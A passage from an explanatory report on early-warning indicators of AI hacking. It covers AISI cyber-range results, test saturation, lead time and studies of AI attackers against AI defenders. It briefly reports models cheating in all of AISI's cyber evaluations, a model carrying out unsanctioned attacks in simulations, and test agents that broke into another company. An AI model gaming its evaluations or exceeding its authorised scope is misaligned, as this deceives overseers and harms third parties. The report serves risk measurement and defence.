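# Lead time and validity in indicators of AI hacking capability

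## What would an early and valid warning of AI hacking look like?

AI hacking is the use of AI systems, mostly large language models, to break into computers and networks or to help a person do so. Models can search software for flaws, write malicious code and carry out some steps of an intrusion on their own. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from 2025. In one, a criminal with limited skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

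Defenders, AI developers and governments want warning of a rise in AI hacking before it reaches them, but AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their risks comes slowly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. People usually try to resolve this dilemma with indicators. An indicator is a quantity that people observe over time because they think it tracks what attackers can do, or are doing, with AI, such as scores on hacking tests or counts of breaches. To be useful, an indicator must move early enough for someone to act, and its movement must reflect a real change in the threat.

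### The chain from capability to statistic

A new AI hacking capability appears in published statistics only after several steps. Attackers gain access to the model, adopt it, and attempt attacks. Some attempts succeed, defenders detect some of the successes, victims report some of those, and someone compiles the reports. Each step takes time, and at most steps only some cases continue to the next.

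The developers of many of the strongest models keep them on their own servers, behind safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) that limit misuse. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's monitoring. In internal evaluations in 2025, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by 6 to 10 months, and it has since measured narrower gaps. For an attacker who wants to avoid monitoring, this lag is roughly the delay between a frontier model gaining a hacking capability and the attacker getting access to it.

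Criminals with access to AI models do not necessarily adopt them. The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a study by Dupont and colleagues of conversations on underground forums between January and July 2025, in which criminals argued over which models to use and generally doubted that AI was much help in attacks. The essay adds that these findings are probably out of date. Far more information is lost near the other end of the chain, when attacks go unreported. The same essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15 percent of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement.

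Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts with AI in a year, 10 percent succeed, defenders detect 60 percent of the successes, and victims report 20 percent of those. The statistics would then include 12 incidents. With all else unchanged, that figure would rise to 24 if attackers doubled their attempts or if victims reported 40 percent of detected successes. Bengio and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the observed growth in attacks, which could reflect help from AI or better detection.

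The common indicators sit at different places on this chain.

| Indicator | Link it observes | What it records | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Capability | Tasks a model solves under set conditions | A developer builds a model and a tester gets access to it |
| Misuse records | Adoption and attempts | Accounts that an AI provider bans for malicious use | Attackers use that provider's model, and the provider notices |
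| Incident investigations | Success and detection | Traces an intruder leaves in a victim's systems | The victim discovers the intrusion and someone investigates |
| Dwell time | Detection | Days an intruder is in a network before defenders detect them | Investigators date both the entry and the discovery |
| Annual breach reports | Reporting and compilation | Incidents pooled over a year | Organisations share their cases and the collection period closes |

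Laboratory tests come in two main forms. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle, which a model solves by retrieving a hidden string. A cyber range is a simulated network where a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack.

Further down the table, the evidence tends to be more realistic but older. A tester can run a cyber range before any attacker has used the model, but the range has no real victims. A breach report covers intrusions by real attackers into real organisations, but each intrusion had to pass through the earlier links before it could appear. This is only a tendency, because the people who hold the evidence also decide when to publish it. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March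 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its total. Verizon's annual breach report carried some of the results. The analysis appeared in June 2026, more than a year after Anthropic learned of the earliest of those accounts.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The vocabulary for early and late indicators comes from economics. The Conference Board (2022), a research organisation that compiles indexes of these indicators, traces the approach to economists at the US National Bureau of Economic Research in the mid-1930s. Leading indicators tend to change direction before the business cycle does. Coincident indicators, such as employment and production, measure economic activity as it happens. Lagging indicators turn after the economy has turned (NDR, *Indexes of Leading, Coincident and Lagging Indicators*, 2025). For AI hacking, a leading indicator moves before a rise in harmful attacks,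 a coincident indicator during it and a lagging indicator after it.

The term "leading indicator", borrowed from economics, can mislead when applied to AI hacking. Economists can check whether an index leads by comparing it with a record of past recessions, which comes from the coincident series that the Conference Board uses to define the business cycle. AI hacking has no comparable series. Bengio and colleagues find that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. So when people call a hacking test a leading indicator, they usually mean that it measures the first step in the chain leading to attacks, and they are guessing that attacks will follow.

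### Lead time, and how much of it remains

Lead time is the time between the moment an indicator signals and the harm it signals. Nobody gets to use all of it. Someone has to publish the signal, and then someone has to decide what to do and do it. What remains is the usable lead time:

usable lead time = lead time − publication delay − time to decide and respond

Suppose a test result comes 180 days before the harm (the numbers are again invented). If the testers take 60 days to publish it and the organisations at risk need 90 days to decide and respond, the defences are ready 30 days before the attacks. If the testers take 100 days to publish, the defences are ten days late, even though the indicator was right and came half a year ahead.

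Flood engineers have long used a similar subtraction. USACE (1996), a technical letter of the US Army Corps of Engineers, starts with the maximum potential warning time, which runs from the start of the storm until the river reaches flood stage. It then subtracts the time for recognition and reaction to get the actual warning time. Recognition and reaction have four parts: observing conditions, acquiring the data, analysing them and preparing a forecast, and spreading the warning. The actual warning time is therefore the time residents have to act. Usable lead time also subtracts the time they need to act, so a result above zero means that they finish before the water comes.

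Dividing the delay into parts shows where time can be saved. Carsell, Pingel and Ford (2004), in *Quantifying the Benefit of a Flood Warning System*, attribute the extra time that a warning system gives to faster data collection, evaluation, notification and decisions, none of which requires a better forecast of the rain. Similarly, a laboratory that published its test results a month sooner would add a month to everyone's usable lead time without improving the test.

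Usable lead time also depends on who is responding. With a 180-day signal and a 60-day publication delay, a company that can tighten its defences in 10 days has 110 days to spare, while a legislature that needs 400 days to pass a law is 280 days too late.

### Missed changes and false alarms

An indicator can fail by missing a real change, so that harm arrives without warning, or by raising a false alarm when the expected harm does not follow. Reducing one kind of failure often increases the other, and longer lead times tend to produce more false alarms.

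*Hydrologic Aspects of Flood Warning* (Dotson and Peters, 1990) shows the trade-off between lead time and false warnings with records from a small creek in Nebraska. Issuing a warning at the first drop of rain would give the longest possible lead time, but it would mean a flood warning every time it rained. Dotson and Peters instead tested a rule that issues a warning whenever the flow at an upstream gauge passes a threshold. Over 29 years, the creek flooded 16 times at the downstream site. With the threshold at 200 cubic feet per second, the rule would have produced 45 warnings, 29 of them false. It would have caught all 16 floods, though two of the warnings would have come after the flooding had started. Only 36 percent of the warnings would have been true, while 69 percent of the floods would have come with at least half an hour's notice. Raising the threshold to about 350 would have made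 70 percent of the warnings true, but only 53 percent of the floods would have come with half an hour's notice. Dotson and Peters judged such a system far less than adequate.

A warning also needs a time window, or nobody can say whether it was false. BIS's *What do EWIs tell us?* (2018) explains how the Bank for International Settlements scores its early warning indicators for banking crises. A signal counts as correct if a crisis breaks out within twelve quarters, and as a false alarm otherwise. Some of those false alarms are warnings that came too soon, five or six years before a crisis that did happen. Warnings about AI hacking raise the same problem. If a model passes a hard test and attacks of that type rise four years later, the test's defenders and critics will disagree about whether it predicted the rise, and they can't settle the question without a window fixed in advance.

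The share of crises an indicator catches is not the chance that a crisis will follow a signal, a distinction also drawn in the BIS box. The stricter threshold there is set to catch at least two thirds of crises, yet the chance of a crisis after an indicator crosses its threshold is only about 50 percent. The gap is wider in the Nebraska case, where a signal accompanied every flood but about two thirds of signals were false alarms. Similarly, even if every major attack wave followed a jump in test scores, a security team could not infer from this how likely the next jump is to be followed by attacks.

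The lead time a warning needs depends on the decision it informs. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises*, a 2013 BIS working paper, judges indicators by how well they suit the policymaker's decision, including the timing and stability of their signals. The gap between the credit-to-GDP ratio and its long-run trend performs best at longer horizons, while the share of income spent on servicing debt performs best at shorter ones.

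### Validity

Dotson and Peters could check their rule against 16 floods. An indicator of AI hacking can be checked against far fewer dated events, so judging it depends heavily on arguments about validity, meaning how far a change in the indicator reflects a real change in what attackers achieve.

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it is named after. Researchers can examine this without waiting for an attack. Bengio and colleagues mention an AI system that placed in the top 3 percent at picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level capture-the-flag hacking competition, and then failed to solve a single challenge at PlaidCTF, a professional one. Labeling the picoCTF score "hacking ability" would have overstated what the system could do. Testers can also understate a model's ability by giving it poor tools or too little time.

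Predictive validity concerns whether a test result forecasts later events outside the test, and only those events can establish it. A test can measure a model's skill accurately and still lack predictive validity, because attackers might have no access to the model, have no use for it, or face a security team that removes them from the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI's hardest range had automated protection on its machines but no human or AI team responding to the intrusion. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre accordingly warned against taking success there as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

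Jackson and colleagues found that many of the thresholds meant to mark unacceptable cyber risk rely solely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios, with weak ties to empirical evidence. Data from real intrusions can also mislead. For example, a fall in dwell time may mean that defenders are looking harder or that intruders are finishing sooner, and those call for opposite reactions.

Some evidence already fits poorly with each of two rules of thumb, that laboratory indicators are early and that real-world indicators are valid. In one case, the public heard about real intrusions before the laboratory results. It had known since November 2025 that the Chinese state-sponsored group had left most of the tactical work of a real campaign to AI. Only in April 2026 did AISI announce that a model had, for the first time, completed a range that simulated an attack on a small and weakly defended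 company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled could take over a harder range, a hardened simulated network. The campaign differs from these results because people still stepped in at its critical decisions, whereas a range tests a model working alone.

A provider's logs give real-world evidence of exactly what an attacker asked a model to do, but they miss everyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* also points out that providers share findings from their logs when it suits them. When defenders use AI to find unknown flaws in real software, as Anthropic did with its Mythos model, the evidence is both realistic and early, because the target is real and no attack has yet taken place.

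Testing the first rule requires pairs of dates, one for when a laboratory result became public and one for when attackers did the same thing to a real organisation. Testing the second requires investigators to establish whether a given incident would have happened without AI, and the traces an intruder leaves are often not enough to tell.

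## How early do laboratory tests register a change?

AISI tested new models for hacking ability throughout 2026, and the laboratory dates in those pairs come from its results. How much warning a result gives depends on when the test became available, when the testers ran the model, when the developer released it, and when the testers published. In the best case, the test already exists, the developer hands over the model before release, and the testers publish at once. In April, AISI had a suitable test and early access to the model. By September, the tests AISI had ready were too easy for the strongest model.

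### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI began testing hacking ability in 2023 with questions in a chat window and later moved to capture-the-flag tasks. It then built cyber ranges, because even the hardest capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines.

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers have laid out a sequence of weaknesses for it to find. The network is small, nobody monitors it, and it lacks the usual defensive tools. AISI does not penalize a model for setting off an alert.

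AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. The average step count gives earlier warning than the completion rate because it rises before a model first completes the range. Opus 4.6 would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail measure, even though it completed half the steps on average.

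OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a second developer's model, also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Today, a Korean news site, dates AISI's report on GPT-5.5 to 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, watching for developers who train models specifically to hack would give little warning, and testers have to run hacking tests on every strong general model.

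AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but AISI cautioned against reading much into this because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, or version, of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that this checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

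The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence by itself, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of a change, and it overturned the April result within weeks. AISI concluded that notable jumps do not always require a new model release. Testing before launch covers only one version of a model, so testers who stop at launch can miss later gains.

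### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security company, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security architecture. Help Net Security describes three separate Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate, management and research parts of the company. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained installation of it. The defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that blocks suspicious activity on individual machines).

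Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy contains no attack path planted by its designers. AISI wants to learn whether a model can discover and exploit one by itself in a network designed with likely threats in mind (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The NCSC's reviewers had found no complete path to the target, according to the Spanish-language site Diario TI. A model that succeeded would therefore have found a path that the network's designers and reviewers had missed.

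Each model started on a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. The machine had a network connection but no login credentials for the company's domains. The model had to recover the password hash of the main administrator account in the research domain. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that an intruder on a Windows network can often use to log in without knowing the password. AISI gave the models this objective but no hints or internet access.

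GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would solve all 12 runs about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result doesn't prove that it always succeeds. The result is still far above the three in ten that Mythos Preview first achieved on an easier range.

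The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were 42.6 hours and $429. The headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long, though $168 is still a small sum for an attacker.

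AISI also observed behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This work drew on cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols.

### What made Zero Energy easier or harder than a real network

The main caveat is that the models skipped the first stage of the attack. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first, but an error in the range's router configuration let them forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected internal services directly. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise". The results are therefore evidence of what the models can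 do once inside a hardened network, but not of whether they could have got in from outside. The models still had no credentials, so they had to carry out the rest of the attack. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test one start from outside the network and one from inside.

The lack of a security team also made the range easier, as did several other conditions. AISI had switched off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly in the simulation. These included Credential Guard, which keeps stored login secrets from intruders, and its absence may matter because the goal was to recover a login secret. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Finally, recovering one administrator's hash is a narrower goal than stealing a company's research or shutting the company down.

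Some of AISI's caveats could mean that the range was either easier or harder to attack than a real network. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities and security. It also had no real users and none of the old, neglected systems that accumulate in a real company. An intruder in a real network has a larger network to explore and more kinds of system to understand, but can also trick an employee or exploit a server that nobody has updated for years. Zero Energy lacked both of these weaknesses, which probably made it harder than many real networks in those two respects.

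AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model of this strength. They are an earlier signal than a test of the public version would be. The lead time ends when someone releases a comparable open-weight model or finds a way around the safeguards.

### Four dates for each result

| Result | Test first available | Model tested | Model released | Result published |
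|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones | By March 2026 | Before deployment | Announced 7 April 2026 | April 2026 |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completes Cooling Tower | By March 2026 | Between the April and May posts | Later version of the model announced on 7 April | May 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra solves Zero Energy | By 10 November 2026 | By 1 December 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
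| GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy | By 10 November 2026 | 10–13 November 2026 | Mid-November 2026 | 1 December 2026 |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were ready before the models that first completed them. By March 2026, AISI had published results for seven models on the two ranges. It could then test Mythos Preview before deployment, compare it with its predecessors, and publish the results in the month it was announced.

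By contrast, AISI published its Zero Energy results after the models had been released. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) dates the start of the rollout to 3 September, so GPT-6 Astra had been in use for 89 days when AISI published. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, and AISI published the result 18 days after testing ended.

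AISI probably could not have run GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy before the rollout, because the range was not finished. AISI says it built its harder ranges after its April report on Mythos Preview, and Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. Five months from 7 April is 7 September, four days after OpenAI began the rollout, so the range could have been ready sooner only if work had begun before April. AISI did test the model in other ways during that time, and on 28 September it published a separate evaluation, which found that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

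Time spent building a test reduces lead time even if the testers publish quickly, because they can't get a result until the test exists. Slow publication also reduces lead time, but that delay starts only after the testers have their result.

The lead time lost because of the missing test can be estimated. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cites AISI's finding that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months. If that lag holds, an open-weight model comparable to GPT-6 Astra would appear between early January and early March 2027, counting from Astra's rollout. A result published on the day of the rollout would have come four to six months ahead of such a model. The actual result came one to three months ahead, so between half and three quarters of the lead time was lost. The estimate is rough because AISI measured the lag on earlier models, and Haigh says only that such capabilities will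 likely reach open models during 2027.

Testers therefore have to start building a test before they need it, and forecast how good models will be when it is finished. AISI forecast that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy test. "It was solved the first time we used it," the institute wrote, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI also kept raising its general forecasts during the year, but models still progressed faster than it predicted, according to a Romanian news report, CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

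Running older models on a new test can partly fill gaps in the record of when capabilities changed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so AISI can place the change between OpenAI's July and September models. This helps researchers compare laboratory results with later attacks, but it came too late to warn anyone about GPT-6 Astra. Because the jump was so abrupt, even a range finished in July might have given little notice unless it also measured partial progress, as The Last Ones does.

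### Saturation

A test is saturated when models solve nearly all its tasks, so it can no longer measure improvement. This happened to part of AISI's narrow cyber suite, a collection of self-contained tasks in areas such as reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and attacks on websites.

AISI uses the suite to estimate time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It then runs a model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time and uses it to calculate a doubling time.

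In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. The UK government published that figure on 18 December in DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 AISI's internal estimate fell to 4.7 months, which implies that the tasks become 5.9 times as long in a year rather than 2.8 times.

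AISI published the new estimate in May. For about three months before that, organisations outside government that relied on its published figure were planning for roughly half the growth that AISI's analysts expected. By the time the new estimate came out, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded that trend as well. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

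The suite had too few hard tasks to measure the time horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit on tokens. A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time, so testers need some tasks long enough for it to fail. Without failures, they can tell that the horizon is long but not whether it is 15 hours or 50.

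Saturation is a serious weakness in a leading indicator because a saturated test gives the least information about the strongest models, whose progress matters most for warning. Scores near 100 percent also have little room to rise, so a reader who sees them level off could conclude that models have stopped improving when the test just lacks harder tasks.

There is good evidence that task lengths were doubling every four to five months until early 2026, but saturation makes their growth since then much less certain. When AISI left out one model at a time from the data before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons. AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were also not fully saturated in April 2026, when Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent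 of expert-level attempts. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

### Are the scores lower bounds?

AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", partly because of the token limit. A model uses tokens to read output, reason and issue commands, and it has to stop when it reaches the limit. In the narrow suite the limit is 2.5 million tokens per task. In the tests of The Last Ones it was 100 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used about 29 times the narrow suite's limit.

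AISI keeps the token limit low so that results stay comparable over the years. Without the limit, success rates on the narrow suite are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. But the limit holds back recent models more than older ones, because recent models make better use of extra tokens. The published doubling time may therefore be too long. AISI later reported that raising such limits changes how fast frontier capability appears to grow, as well as how capable each model appears to be.

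Test results also depend on the tools around the model. AISI measures its time horizons with a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work. An attacker could build a better scaffold, let the model search the internet, or steer it when it gets stuck. AISI says that better scaffolding, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve on the Zero Energy results, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

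Critics object that laboratory tests exaggerate the danger. The tests' low budgets and simple tools are good reasons to think that the model could do more in the same simulated network, but they do not show that an attacker could do as much in a real one. AISI says its time horizons do not show how the capabilities translate to defended systems. A score can therefore underestimate what the model can do and still be too high as a forecast of attacks.

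A score is not always a lower bound on a model's ability. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that gets the hidden string by a shortcut outside the intended task receives credit for a skill it may not have. The router error in Zero Energy likewise let the models skip a stage that AISI had meant to test. Before treating a score as a lower bound, testers have to read the records of the runs and check how the model reached its goal.

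## Do laboratory results carry over to real, defended networks?

Testers can read the records of a run to establish whether a model earned its score, but those records don't show whether an attacker with the same model could break into a company that is trying to keep intruders out. The available evidence on this second question, predictive validity, is indirect. It includes studies that add a condition laboratory tests usually lack, such as a live defender or a real network, and an accident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's test agents broke into another company.

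### Which steps are worth testing

A test can forecast attacks only if it measures a skill that attackers need but currently lack. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such skills in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). They analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Attackers had sought help with, among other things, researching published software flaws, writing more convincing scam emails and finding sensitive documents in large stores of data.

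The researchers chose seven common and damaging types of attack from these attempts and from records of earlier incidents. The seven are phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a service until it fails), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting traffic between two parties), SQL injection (inserting commands into a website's database), cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page that other people visit) and zero-day attacks (exploiting flaws that defenders don't know about). They then mapped these attacks onto the attack chain, a standard seven-stage description of an intrusion. The attacker scouts the target, prepares a weapon such as a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a flaw, establishes lasting access, controls the system remotely, and steals or damages something.

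Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI is that it could make the most laborious stages of an attack easy. In a hypothetical attack that takes 100 hours of skilled work, 70 go to finding an unknown flaw, 20 to avoiding detection and 10 to scouting. A model that does all the scouting saves 10 hours, while one that halves the time spent finding the flaw saves 35. A perfect score on a scouting test would therefore matter less here than a middling score on a test of finding flaws.

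To find the stages of an attack that take the most resources, which they call bottlenecks, the researchers studied detailed records of past intrusions and asked experts to estimate the resources each stage had taken. They acknowledge that such estimates are subjective. They then gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished tasks of three kinds: finding and exploiting flaws, evading detection, and attacking a simulated network. The model could issue only 30 commands per task, and it solved 11 of the 50. It succeeded most often at evading detection (40 percent) and least often at exploiting flaws (about 6 percent).

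We can infer from this approach where a better model would save attackers effort, but not that attacks would follow, because the tasks were still capture-the-flag puzzles and the researchers had no later attacks to compare the scores with. Their evidence of misuse also came partly from activity on Gemini, so it is weaker for groups that use other models.

### Where GPT-6 Astra improved and where it did not

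Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives results for the same three kinds of task. Irregular tests AI models for hacking ability and worked with OpenAI on this evaluation. The percentages are average success rates on 22 short tasks, and the last row is a simple average of the other three.

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
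| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Average of the three | 77% | 84% |

The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, reached the top of the scale on two skills but barely changed on the third, evasion. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that it was somewhat better at everything. It solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once, and since it never failed at the first two skills, both unsolved tasks must have tested evasion.

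How much these gains help an attacker depends on whether anyone is monitoring the network. If an attack needs only the first two skills, and success at one does not affect success at the other, the chance of completing it would rise from 80 to 100 percent between the two models. If the attack also needs evasion, the chance would rise only from 41 to 52 percent, and further progress on the first two skills could not increase it. These figures are only illustrative, because the success rate on a short task is not the probability of breaching a company. But they suggest that monitoring still hinders this model, while an organisation that relies on nobody finding its flaws is more vulnerable than before.

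Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, was better at staying hidden than at exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues thought the evasion tasks might have been easier because they needed fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. Newer models produce such sequences more reliably, which may be why they are now better at exploitation than evasion. The two evaluations used different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive. It is still a reason to repeat the search for bottlenecks with each generation of models, because the skill that most limits attackers may change.

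Irregular also ran FrontierCyber, a more realistic test of models' ability to find flaws. It uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a browser component and a mobile device. These results carry over to real networks more directly than puzzle scores do, because an attacker would encounter the same products in real organisations.

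These tests still cover only part of an attack. The testers switched off a layer of the browser's protection, for example, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser. Neither model solved a challenge in the top difficulty class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular graded the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the grades may not match what models find difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the Easy challenges and 17 percent of the Hard ones, and GPT-6 Astra solved 30 percent of the Medium challenges and 39 percent of the Hard ones. If the grades do not match, failure in the top class is weaker evidence of a limit on a model's ability than it appears.

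### What happens when a defender fights back

A defender can change passwords, block connections and isolate machines during an attack. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 simulated attacks against AI defenders that could do these things. Its main question is whether AI attackers can imitate known state hacking groups, but its results also bear on whether a defender makes a difference.

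In every run, the attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five groups. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, where many of the researchers work. Each pairing ran once on each of two networks. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

One network imitated a technology company's and had about 20 machines. Some of its equipment still had default passwords, and an intruder who had broken into one machine could easily move to others. The other network, a military training scenario, had about 15 machines belonging to two organisations, with strict barriers between parts of the network.

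| Network | Defender | Machines taken over in each of five runs | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 | Attacker won all five |
| Company | alias2-mini | 6, 10, 10, 11, 12 | Attacker won all five |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Defender won all five |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 | Defender won four, one draw |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone decided who won, but the results split less cleanly by layout than they report. They counted one run with two captured machines as a win for the attacker and another such run as a win for the defender, because the attacker broke through only after the defender's session had ended. Two networks are also too few to isolate the effect of layout, especially when they differed in other ways, such as the preset passwords.

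Another problem is that a five-and-a-half-hour attack on the military network would probably have failed even without a defender. In earlier work on the same networks, an unopposed AI attacker needed about 4 hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours, over several sessions, to take over the military one. The researchers reply that their attackers had run out of new approaches and begun to repeat themselves well before the end. A slightly longer session is therefore unlikely to have changed the result, but this does not show that the defender caused it.

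The earlier work better shows the effect of a defender because it includes runs without one. Mayoral-Vilches et al. (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, found that attackers succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time without a defender, depending on the scenario. An AI defender reduced their success rate to between 0 and 55 percent. *Synthetic APTs*, which shares several authors with that study, describes the same result as a reduction by 0 to 55 percent. That wording changes the meaning, because a reduction by 0 percent would mean that the defender had no effect in some scenarios.

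Detecting the attacker did not reliably help the defender. In the run with the fastest detection, at eight minutes, the attacker still went on to capture 12 machines, including the defender's own. Preparation mattered more, and attackers got less far when the defender had replaced the preset passwords before the attack. If those passwords were still in place, the attacker used them. In eight of the ten runs on the company network, the attacker also used the defender's own management software against it.

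The experiments suggest that an active AI defender will not protect a network with preset passwords from a model as strong as Opus 4.6. They provide little evidence about human security teams, which might do better than the AI defenders that sometimes locked themselves out of their own machines. They also do not show that barriers between parts of a network will stop later, stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra.

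### AI agents and professionals on the same live network

Organisations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the flaws. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these professionals with several AI agents on the same university network, which had about 8,000 machines in daily use. Each got an account with a student's permissions. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, and the researchers counted only the agents' first ten hours.

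The researchers also built their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises others, assigns them tasks and has the findings checked before submission. Each participant's score combined the technical difficulty and severity of the flaws they found. The better of two ARTEMIS versions, which used a mix of models, came second overall, beating nine of the ten professionals. Of its 11 submitted findings, 9 were valid.

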